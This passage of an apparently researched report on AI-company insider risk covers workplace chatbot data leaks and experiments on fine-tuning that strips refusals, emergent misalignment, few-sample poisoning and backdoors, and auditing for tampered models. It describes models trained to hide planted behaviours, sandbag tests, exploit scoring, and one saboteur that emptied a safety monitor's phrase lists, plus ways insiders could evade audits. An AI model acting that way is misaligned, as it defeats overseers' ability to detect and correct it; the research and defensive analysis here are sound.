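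In many retellings, this became a claim that 77% of employees leak secrets. An AI-generated summary in an incident database, OECD's *Widespread Corporate Data Leaks via ChatGPT Use by Employees* (2025), says 77% of employees paste sensitive company data. Underhill (2025), *77% of Employees Leak Data via ChatGPT, Report Finds*, puts the claim in its headline, but the article gives 77% as ChatGPT's share of access to online chatbots and says about 18% of employees paste data. Both of the article's figures come from an older document, LayerX's *Enterprise GenAI Security Report 2025*. People Matters' *77% of employees share company secrets on ChatGPT* has the same mismatch. Two unrelated statistics were both 77%, which probably added to the confusion.

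In the older report, LayerX found that fewer than 1% of employees uploaded files to AI tools, but later the same year it put the figure at 25%, which also casts doubt on how stable these measurements are. A jump of that size looks more like a change in method or in the mix of customers than a change in habits, though LayerX does not explain it. The share of employees pasting sensitive data may have changed much less. A still earlier LayerX study of 10,000 employees put it at 6%, according to SoS-VO's *6% of Employees Paste Sensitive Data into GenAI tools as ChatGPT*, and the later figures imply 8 to 10%.

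LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* uses another unit, the conversation. It reports that 6.48% of workplace AI conversations contained sensitive data. Most of these contained personal data, a category that includes employees' names and email addresses, so asking a chatbot to polish a note to a colleague might count. Financial data appeared in 0.96% of conversations, and technical secrets such as passwords for software services in 0.94%.

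### Personal accounts

LayerX found that 47% of workplace AI conversations used personal accounts, which the employer's contracts seldom cover. Netskope also reported 47%, but it measured the share of AI users who use personal AI apps at all, so the match is a coincidence. For ChatGPT alone, Cyberhaven found that personal accounts made up 32% of use, while LayerX found that they made up 62% of conversations. The two companies have different customers, which may explain some of the difference.

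Staff who sign in with a work address may still be using a personal licence. LayerX found that this was true of 14% of conversations under a corporate identity, and warns that the provider may train on that text. Together with conversations on personal accounts, these bring the share of all conversations outside a company licence to about 55%.

Campus Technology's *Study* (2025) reports Harmonic's finding that 63.8% of ChatGPT users were on free plans. Harmonic's own article on 2025, which covers a later period and five chatbot providers, attributes 16.9% of sensitive instances (98,034) to free personal accounts. The figures can both be right if people with free accounts use them lightly or keep confidential work out of them. Harmonic says IT has "zero visibility" into these accounts, although its own software counted all 98,034 instances in its customers' browsers.

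### What employees say about themselves

Surveys can reach people whose employers have never bought monitoring software. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). The University of Melbourne team led the design, data collection and analysis, working with the consultancy KPMG. More than 32,000 respondents were workers. Of these, 58% said they intentionally used AI at work, and almost half admitted to using it inappropriately, according to the University of Melbourne's *Media and Events* page. Inappropriate use covers more than entering confidential material, so this figure does not measure how many workers entered such material.

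Survey answers can understate what staff put into prompts. Some respondents will not admit to breaking a rule even anonymously, others have forgotten, and those who don't realise that a document is confidential can't report having pasted confidential material. But respondents can report prompts they typed on their own phones, which an employer's software never records, and say whether their manager had approved.

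Traffic counts do not depend on employees remembering or admitting what they put into prompts. However, LayerX's software must still infer whether a string of digits is a real card number or a made-up one in a test file, even though the company contrasts its data with self-reports and promises "no guesswork". The software may also flag material that the employee was allowed to share. These errors inflate the count, though it can also miss leaks through personal devices and secrets that employees describe in their own words. On a monitored laptop, traffic data will therefore tend to overstate wrongdoing, while surveys tend to understate it.

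The two methods also answer different questions. A survey asks whether a person has ever done something, and a traffic count gives the share of events. LayerX found that half of users had 12 conversations or fewer. If each conversation independently had a 6.48% chance of containing sensitive data, a person with 12 would have a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.0648)¹² ≈ 0.55

of sharing some at least once. A 6% rate per conversation is therefore compatible with about half of users having done it. The real share is probably lower, because the same people tend to do it repeatedly and the conversations are not independent. Still, a survey result near 50% and a traffic result near 6% need not contradict each other.

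### Why staff do it, and whether approved tools help

The vendors mostly assert employees' motives without evidence. Cyberhaven writes that employees usually want faster answers and that malice does not drive the trend. This is plausible and fits the three Samsung employees who wanted working code and meeting minutes, but data about where text went cannot show why someone sent it. Harmonic lists several reasons for using personal accounts, without figures for any of them: the company has not bought licences, the company's version has tighter limits, people like what they use at home, or nobody told them that an approved tool exists.

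Netskope has some indirect evidence on convenience. The share of AI users who switch between personal and company accounts rose from 4% to 9% in a year. These people sometimes used personal accounts even though they had an approved tool, which suggests that the tool lacked something they wanted.

It is harder to establish whether approved tools reduce leakage. Netskope found that over the same year, the share of AI users with company accounts rose from 25% to 62%, while the share using personal apps fell from 78% to 47%. But the number of AI users at the average organisation tripled, so the number using personal apps would have risen by about 80%. Violations doubled while prompts grew sixfold, so violations per prompt fell by about two-thirds. Approved tools may have contributed to this fall, but employees may also have started asking more trivial questions, and Netskope suspects that detection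 has lagged behind use.

Comparing workplace and consumer products gives no clearer answer. LayerX found sensitive data in 3.65% of conversations with Microsoft's workplace assistant, Copilot M365, and in 8.31% of those with the consumer version. With Google's Gemini the order reversed, at 6.14% for the enterprise version and 4.50% for the consumer one. The Gemini result may even be what a company wants, since staff who have been told that one tool is safe for confidential work should use it for that work. Counting sensitive text in an approved tool as a leak is a mistake, because providing such a tool is a way to prevent leaks.

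Harmonic describes an unnamed organisation whose engineers used fifteen coding tools. The organisation gave them an approved assistant and added software to detect login credentials, and credential exposure then fell to zero. Because it made both changes together, the case does not show which of them worked.

The vendors also disagree about blocking. Harmonic argues that employees respond to blocks by moving to personal devices and home networks. Netskope calls blocking very effective, because the number of AI apps it tracks rose fivefold in a year while the average organisation went from using six to only eight. But an employee who switched to a phone after being blocked would look like a success in Netskope's data. Researchers could settle this with a controlled trial, giving some teams an approved tool before others and asking both groups about their AI use on all devices.

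### Vendors' interests and the missing AI developers

All five counts come from companies that sell a remedy for the problem they measure. LayerX, which sells a browser extension, concludes that "only browser-level enforcement" can provide the control companies need, and ends its report with a product pitch. Akamai, a larger security company, has since bought LayerX and republished its data. *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* (Gomez, 2026), the Akamai version, reports that more than 14% of workplace AI conversations involved personal subscriptions. LayerX had given that figure as a share of conversations under corporate identities only, which works out to about 8% of all conversations.

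A commercial motive doesn't make the numbers false, and Harmonic published a rate well below its earlier one. The harder problem is that companies that buy monitoring software aren't a random sample of employers. They may have bought it after a leak, so their staff could be unusually careless. Or they may be unusually strict, as Harmonic implies when it calls its customers "security-conscious". Nobody knows which effect is larger.

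None of these counts covers AI developers separately, so the closest comparisons are with technical staff in general. Cyberhaven found that 40.5% of employees in the technology sector used AI tools, the highest share of any industry, and that more than 60% of employees in engineering departments did. Netskope found source code in 42% of AI-related violations and regulated data, such as health and financial records, in 32%. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* mistakenly puts regulated data first, at 54%, which is Netskope's figure for uploads to personal cloud apps. The error matters for an AI company because source code was the most common type of data in the AI-related violations.

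Staff at an AI company probably use AI more than most people, but they can also use their own company's models, which could make outside chatbots less tempting. Typing text into an internal assistant does not send it outside the company. Much of the remaining risk may come from coding assistants that run in a code editor or a terminal, which browser-based counts such as LayerX's and Harmonic's do not cover. Cyberhaven found that the share of developers using coding assistants rose from about 20% to 49.5% during 2025.

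## Experiments on what a small fine-tuning run can change or expose

Security companies count millions of cases of people pasting confidential data into prompts, but nobody publishes a count of unauthorised fine-tuning runs. The evidence on these runs comes from experiments in which researchers retrain a model on data they choose and compare its behaviour before and after. These experiments can show how much one run changes a model's behaviour, but not how often staff at AI companies start unauthorised runs.

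### Loss of refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small model with public weights. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions, had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5, and counted the share with the worst grade. Training on ten harmful examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50% for Llama. Training on ten other examples, which contained nothing harmful and only taught the model to obey, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 87.3%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of these examples.

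A careless insider is more likely to use ordinary data. Qi and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and the share of worst-grade answers went from 5.5% to 31.8%. (The starting figure differs because this test used another system prompt.)

Both models are now obsolete, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models, using five harmless datasets and only 1,600 examples per run. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the versions. The original Ministral-8B already complied with 24.3% of harmful requests, and one fine-tuned version complied with 91.7%.

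The kind of data made a large difference. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in every model, typically by about 22 points. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, but maths training raised compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Llama-3.1-8B after training on the same maths dataset, though that model barely changed in the larger experiment. Different training settings or tests may explain the conflict, but a company can't assume that a run is safe because its data is ordinary.

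The outcome of a fine-tuning run also depends partly on chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with the same model and dataset but a different random seed, harmful compliance typically differed by 5 points and sometimes by as much as 26. So if an investigator reruns an employee's job and gets a well-behaved model, the employee's own model may still have behaved badly.

Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning weakens refusals by making the model forget which requests are harmful. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in every version. At the last position before the answer begins, it kept a median of 38% of its original separation in the versions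 with weakened refusals, against 87% in the others. The fine-tuned models therefore retain the information that a request is harmful, but something changes at the point where they start to answer. That would help explain why so little training is enough to weaken refusals, although the experiment does not prove that this change is the cause.

The largest of these models had 32 billion weights, and the study did not cover reinforcement learning. Results for the biggest commercial models could differ in either direction.

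### Emergent misalignment

Training on one narrow bad task can also change behaviour unrelated to it, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time to eight questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

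These rates depend heavily on the questions asked. On a broader set of 48 questions, GPT-4o's rate was 6%, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training data had asked for it, say for teaching. The insecure code alone was not enough to cause broad misalignment, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind it matters. They also compared the misaligned insecure-code models with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The misaligned insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, so a company that tested only refusals might pass a model that volunteers malicious advice.

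*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts surveyed before the results were known failed to predict that fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task can make it broadly misaligned. The paper also finds that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but that broad misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution.

A popular explanation is that models already contain something like a malicious character, learned from ordinary text, and that the narrow training strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a pattern of internal activity in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers at rates up to 45.4%. This is strong evidence, but it comes from one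 model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer each of them afterwards.

Later work makes the effect look much less uniform. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause it. They measured eight behaviours, including deception and dangerous advice, on subjects outside the training data. If r is the rate of a bad behaviour before training and r′ the rate after, their score is

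Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306, Gemma-4-31B 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001.

The near-zero score for Qwen3.8-27B may understate how much fine-tuning can change it. Its architecture is unusual, and the adapters reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers, so another training method might have had more effect. Ministral's score may be inflated, because the model also lost nearly 7 points on ability tests and some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with model size, whereas Betley and colleagues found a stronger effect in more capable models. Each combination had only one training run, which is limited evidence given how much chance affected the refusal results.

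Domingues and colleagues also put the original eight questions to their models. The misalignment rate across the eight models trained on insecure code was 0.00, but discriminatory answers had risen by 0.18 on the study's own scale. An insider who trained a coding assistant to write flawed login code might therefore also damage its behaviour on other tasks in ways that the eight questions miss.

### A few hundred planted documents

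An insider who can edit a dataset may not need to start a run, because they can add documents to the training data for a colleague's approved run. Researchers call this data poisoning. The aim is often to plant a backdoor that a trigger word or phrase activates.

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment on how many planted documents it takes to poison a model, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The planted documents were meant to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments a model processes).

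The number of poisoned documents an attacker needed did not grow in proportion to the training data, contrary to what researchers had previously assumed. If it had, large models would have been harder to poison, and the 13-billion-weight model would have needed over twenty times as many documents as the smallest. The result also held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how well the trigger worked.

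However, gibberish is easy to teach and measure, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, such as writing code with hidden flaws. *SilentCall* (2026) partly addresses this by testing a harder task, in which a trigger makes an AI agent take a hidden action with its software tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a small model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and backdoors commonly succeeded from about 1,000. As in the larger study, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The threshold was higher, but an employee could still fit a thousand examples in one ordinary file.

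Anthropic adds that an outside attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into a company's training data, not the number of documents needed. An insider who can write to the dataset does not have that problem, so the finding is more worrying for insider risk than for the open-web attacks it mainly addresses.

Diluting a suspicious dataset with clean data is an unreliable defence and can backfire. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

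The proposed explanation is that the first dataset always presents the task and the name together, so nothing in it links the odd behaviour to the name in particular. The clean examples supply the missing contrast. In a similar experiment with examples of cheating on tests, misaligned answers under the trigger rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. A reviewer who trains a test model on a suspicious file alone may find nothing wrong, even though the same file creates a backdoor in the full run.

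Qi and colleagues measured how well a backdoor can evade ordinary safety tests. After they built one into GPT-3.5 Turbo, its answers received the worst grade on 4.2% of plain harmful requests and 63.3% of those with the trigger. Specialised audits are better at detecting harmful fine-tuning. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an automated auditor that caught 56.2% of harmful fine-tunes while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones.

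### Whether the changes survive later training

Most of these experiments end when the harmful training ends. A company usually goes on to do more fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and safety training, which may undo some of the damage. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors, a trigger that switched the model's language. They did not test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings on the question as inconclusive.

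*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed a model through later stages of training. At the lowest poisoning rates, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the final round of reinforcement learning. The lowest rate was 0.0005% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000 tokens if the rate is a share of tokens. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The two experiments planted different behaviours, and the newer result comes from single runs of a model with 4 billion weights. Still, it suggests that a few hundred documents planted in the pretraining data may have little effect by the time the model is released.

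Deliberate repair reduces the damage but does not fully restore the original model. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to a fine-tuning run with 100 harmful ones, the share of answers graded most harmful fell from 91.8% to 23%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance remains an unsolved problem.

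How much an insider can change a model therefore depends heavily on when they act. Later training can undo the effect of text slipped into the first months of training, whereas an adapter loaded onto a finished model is followed by no further training. The experiments on refusals and emergent misalignment mostly resemble the adapter case.

### Memorisation of confidential records

Fine-tuning can also copy information into a model. It adjusts the weights to make each token of the training text more probable, whether the text is a customer's address or anything else. With enough training, a person who types the beginning of a record may get the rest of it back.

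The arithmetic explains why extra training can matter so much. Suppose a record is 50 tokens long and the model gives each correct next token a probability of 90%. The chance of producing the whole record word for word is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005,

or about one in 200. If more training raises the probability per token to 99%, the chance becomes 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. A second or third pass over the same files may therefore turn a record that almost nobody could recover into one that appears on most attempts. Repetition within the data works the same way, so a customer whose details appear in a dozen complaints is at greater risk than one who wrote once.

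In 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some from text that appeared in only one training document. They also compared versions of GPT-2 and found that larger models tend to memorise more. The passages came from GPT-2's original training on web pages, whereas a fine-tuning dataset is far smaller and developers often train a model on it several times.

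Researchers measure memorisation by planting made-up secrets, called canaries, in the training data and trying to extract them from the model. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) uses this method to study malicious code hidden in a model's software. In its baseline, fake secrets make up 0.37% of all tokens, to match the share of private data that occurs naturally in a collection of emails.

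One way to score a canary is to rank every possible secret of the same form by how probable the model finds it. Its exposure is then

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true one).

A six-digit code has a million possible values. If the true code ranks first, its exposure is about 20, and an attacker could guess it on the first try. If it ranks 500,000th, its exposure is 1, and the model gives the attacker almost no help.

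Extraction rates from one training run are a poor guide to another, because they depend on how often the secret appeared in the data, how many passes the training made, how much of the secret the tester supplies and how many attempts the tester makes. A company would learn more about its own risk by planting canaries in its own data than by relying on a published rate.

The layout of the data also affects what a model can expose. Many fine-tuning runs, including those of Domingues and colleagues, train the model only on the assistant's answers, not the user's messages. If a team trains a support model on real complaints, this gives some protection to what the customers wrote but much less to the replies, in which staff may have repeated a customer's name, address and order history.

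An unauthorised run on a restricted folder can therefore let people extract the folder's contents through prompts without appearing in its access records. The same run may weaken the model's refusals, including any that would have stopped it from giving out personal details. An insider could also add a backdoor, and Anthropic mentions models poisoned to release sensitive data when a prompt contains a chosen phrase.

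Deleting the folder afterwards does not undo any of this. The company would have to find and withdraw every copy of the retrained model, then go back to a checkpoint from before the run.

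## Experiments on detecting a tampered model

A company cannot withdraw a retrained model until it knows that someone has changed it. Comparing the model's file with the approved checkpoint can show that the weights differ, but not how the difference affects the model's behaviour, and it misses an adapter loaded separately. If the tampering happened during an approved training run, there may be no clean version to compare the model with. Researchers have therefore tested model audits, which examine a finished model for behaviour its developers did not intend. In a typical test, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team, or an AI agent, tries to find it.

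The results depend heavily on what the auditor is allowed to see. An outside auditor can usually see only the model's answers, while the company that trained the model can also examine its training data, earlier checkpoints and weights.

### Questioning the model

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some flattered the user, for example, and others cheated on impossible coding problems by writing the expected results into their code. Further training taught the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. Even by this lenient standard, an agent with an ordinary chat window succeeded in only 35.5% of runs.

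The most successful tool, which had a second AI model write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Another useful tool made the suspect model write the user's next message instead of its own. Ordinary questioning rarely uncovered one planted behaviour, which was to give Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. With this second tool, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

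These gains largely disappeared on the models that were best at concealment, which Sheshadri and colleagues had trained on sample conversations showing the behaviour and then penalised for confessing. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A malicious insider could use the same training methods, so this lower rate is probably the better guide to detecting a malicious insider's tampering.

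Anthropic's pre-release audit did better in a blind test. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. When one saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious phrases, so the monitor ran but detected nothing. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does the same job in real audits reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

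The agent's summary reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but it then averaged scores over thousands of conversations, which hid the evidence. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. None of the saboteurs had been trained to conceal their behaviour, so the experiment tested only the easy case.

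The UK AI Security Institute ran a much harder test, in which one team tried to fool the other. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests of ability. An insider might want this behaviour to get a dangerous model through review. The auditors spent 160 person-hours examining the models' answers and internal activity. They identified one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

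The two tampered models had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked genuine. The harmless ones had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, which the opposing team had added to mislead the auditors. Real models also have odd habits, so an auditor who treats every one as evidence of tampering will accuse many innocent researchers.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that questioning a model was a poor way to detect that it had been trained to favour one party, and that checking its training data worked better.

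### Reading the training data

The simplest check on training data is to run every example through a content filter, but this fails when no single example looks harmful. Egler and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the data for eight harmful fine-tuning runs, and it flagged nothing in most of the datasets. One dataset mixed ten harmful examples with 990 from a public collection of ordinary assistant answers. The tool missed all ten, even though it flags more than a tenth of that public collection.

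Their alternative, published in October 2025, was an auditing agent for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. The agent checks each customer's job before anyone uses the resulting model. It is an ordinary AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, with written instructions and access to three things: the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model. It has six tools:

- a viewer that shows one training example at a time;
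- a summary of the whole dataset, written by other AI models working through it in chunks;
- a way to put the same question to both models;
- a standard set of 330 harmful requests, with a count of how many the model answers;
- the same 330 requests with a chosen system prompt, trigger phrase or code applied to them;
- a Python environment for running short programs.

The agent may use these in any order, but a successful audit tends to follow a pattern. The agent reads some examples and guesses what the data teaches. It then asks both models a harmful question in the form the data suggests. If only the fine-tuned model complies, the agent may run the full set of requests in that form. Finally, it gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10 and explains its reasons. The company chooses a threshold and treats any score at or above it as an alarm.

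One attack taught a model to converse in a substitution cipher. The harmful training examples were all in cipher, so a filter received only scrambled letters. The agent worked out the cipher from three examples and used it to ask how to make a bomb. The original model replied that the message looked scrambled. The fine-tuned model replied with instructions in the same cipher, which the agent decoded.

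Of the eight harmful runs, two used a system prompt that unlocked compliance, and two used codes, one of which hid each word of the message at the end of a line of verse. Another was the run with the ten buried examples. Two trained on the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment, one openly and one behind a trigger. The last used lists of numbers written by a misaligned model. For comparison, Egler and colleagues made five harmless runs, two on general assistant datasets and one each on questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for all thirteen.

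For each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful runs and 100 of harmless ones. With all six tools and a threshold of 9, it caught 56.2% of harmful runs, with a false positive rate of 1%. Access to the training data made a large difference. At the same false positive rate, an agent that could only question the two models caught 1.4%, and one that could only read the data caught 23.1%. An agent that could do both and also had the tailored set of harmful requests caught 47.7%.

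The 56.2% detection rate depends on how the agent scored a single harmless run. It allows for a 1% false positive rate, which is one false alarm in 100 audits. When the researchers allowed none, the same six tools caught only 6.2%. The 100 audits also covered only five harmless models, which are far less varied than the legitimate work at an AI company.

Pooling several audits made detection more reliable. Ten agents audited the same job separately, then another agent read their findings and investigated further. Using only the dataset and questions to both models, this method caught 49.4% of harmful runs with no false alarms. A single agent with the same tools caught 5.6%.

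The agent was worst at detecting the run on lists of numbers, which contain nothing visibly wrong. It also struggled with the code hidden in verse, because it had to keep track of word order over a long passage. It usually missed the ten buried examples unless it had the summary of the whole dataset. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent with misleading data and failed, but they expect a skilled attacker might succeed, perhaps by using added training examples to tell the agent that the dataset is safe.

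Some of the false alarms had a reasonable basis, because the training had weakened the model's refusals even though the person who did it meant no harm. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent. Alpaca, one of the assistant datasets, had also weakened refusals in earlier experiments.

In a simple audit, a single agent that had the dataset and could question both models caught 20.3% of harmful fine-tuning runs at a 1% false positive rate. The audit took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning. The more successful versions of the audit cost more.

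Much of this method would carry over to staff who fine-tune models through an internal service, because the company would have the data and both models. But an engineer with direct access to the computing cluster can train with their own script and give the auditor a cleaned-up dataset, so the company also needs a lineage record of what the run actually used. The engineer may also be able to read the auditor's instructions and revise a dataset until it passes.

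The risk score would often be the wrong measure, too, because it estimates how dangerous the new model is, not whether anyone approved it. A helpful-only model made for a safety team should score close to 10, while an engineer's unapproved run on marketing copy should score close to 0. Egler and colleagues also assume that the original model is harmless, but staff often start from checkpoints that have not finished safety training. The agent is therefore better suited to flagging runs for human review than to deciding who broke a rule, especially as most alarms will be false if violations are rare.

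### Comparing the model before and after training

A company that has both versions of a model can compare their internal activity as well as their answers. As a model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave both versions the same 10,000 pieces of random web text and recorded these numbers at a middle layer. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

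δ = average of (activity after fine-tuning − activity before).

δ often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning data, even though the web text was unrelated to it. The researchers read δ by translating it into the words it most resembled, and by adding an enlarged copy of it to the model's activity while the model answered everyday requests. For a model trained on false baking advice, the words included "culinary", and with the enlarged copy added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista with a method for baking a cake.

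They tested this on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An AI agent that had these results and could ask five questions identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with fifty questions. The first agent got the details of the training mostly right for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by favouring baking-related text whatever the input. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, no agent's average grade exceeded the grade for naming the topic. Even a tenth as much web text weakened the traces considerably.

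That is a serious weakness against a deliberate insider, who can easily add ordinary text. Adding this text sometimes made the models learn the false facts less well, so it may also weaken the planted behaviour. But Souly and colleagues found that a hundredfold increase in clean data barely affected how well their trigger worked, so an insider may be able to hide the traces and keep the backdoor.

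The comparison is more promising for investigating a careless or hurried run. It worked about equally well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a much earlier checkpoint, from before its training as a chat assistant, so an investigator who cannot find the exact starting model might manage with an older one. An approved run on a narrow subject leaves the same kind of trace, so if the comparison suggests that a model learned from customer complaints, the investigator must still find out whether anyone had permission to use them.

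### Training the suspect model further

Another approach is to train the suspect model a little more and measure how quickly it learns. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reasoned that a model with a hidden behaviour should need less training to show it openly than a model without one. They fine-tuned models on blatant examples of a behaviour while updating only a small, random share of the weights. If p is that share, they measured

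R = (score after updating the share p) / (score after updating all of them),

where the score is how strongly the model shows the behaviour. An R close to 1 means that the restricted training worked nearly as well as the full training. If p is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour and the difference disappears. Shares between 3% and 25% usually worked best.

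In the main experiment, five models behaved badly only when a system prompt suggested that nobody would review their answers. Ten questioning techniques could not distinguish them from five matched controls, but the restricted training separated every pair. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, though finding prompts that trigger this takes a large search. With 5% of the adapter's weights updated, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the same search had not found in the model.

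An auditor using this method does not need to know the trigger, which is a big advantage over questioning. But they must guess the behaviour, or something close to it, and have another model or other behaviours for comparison. Kane and colleagues did not test the method against others in a realistic audit or report a false positive rate.

The UK test shows why that rate matters. In its second phase, Taylor and colleagues let the auditors train the five models. Training on a single correct worked answer was enough to restore full performance in both underperforming models. However, it sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training mainly to remove hidden underperformance. A company can apply it to every model before testing for dangerous capabilities, without first deciding which ones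 were tampered with.

### Examining weights and internal activity

An auditor with access to the weights can also look for signs of hidden behaviour inside a single model. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, four teams searched a model for an objective it had learned to conceal, which was to exploit the scoring system used in its training. Three teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

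Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes how AI agents did on the same problem. A single agent solved it in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The agents needed a tool for searching the training data by meaning, as well as interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into concepts a person can read. Anthropic developed the agents on the same exercise it used to test them, so they may succeed less often on other models.

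Interpretability tools were less useful across the 56 models of *AuditBench* than in the Anthropic exercise, perhaps partly because the agents in *AuditBench* could not search the training data. The tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on those trained hardest to conceal their faults. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to report faults they did not have, which the agent wasted time investigating.

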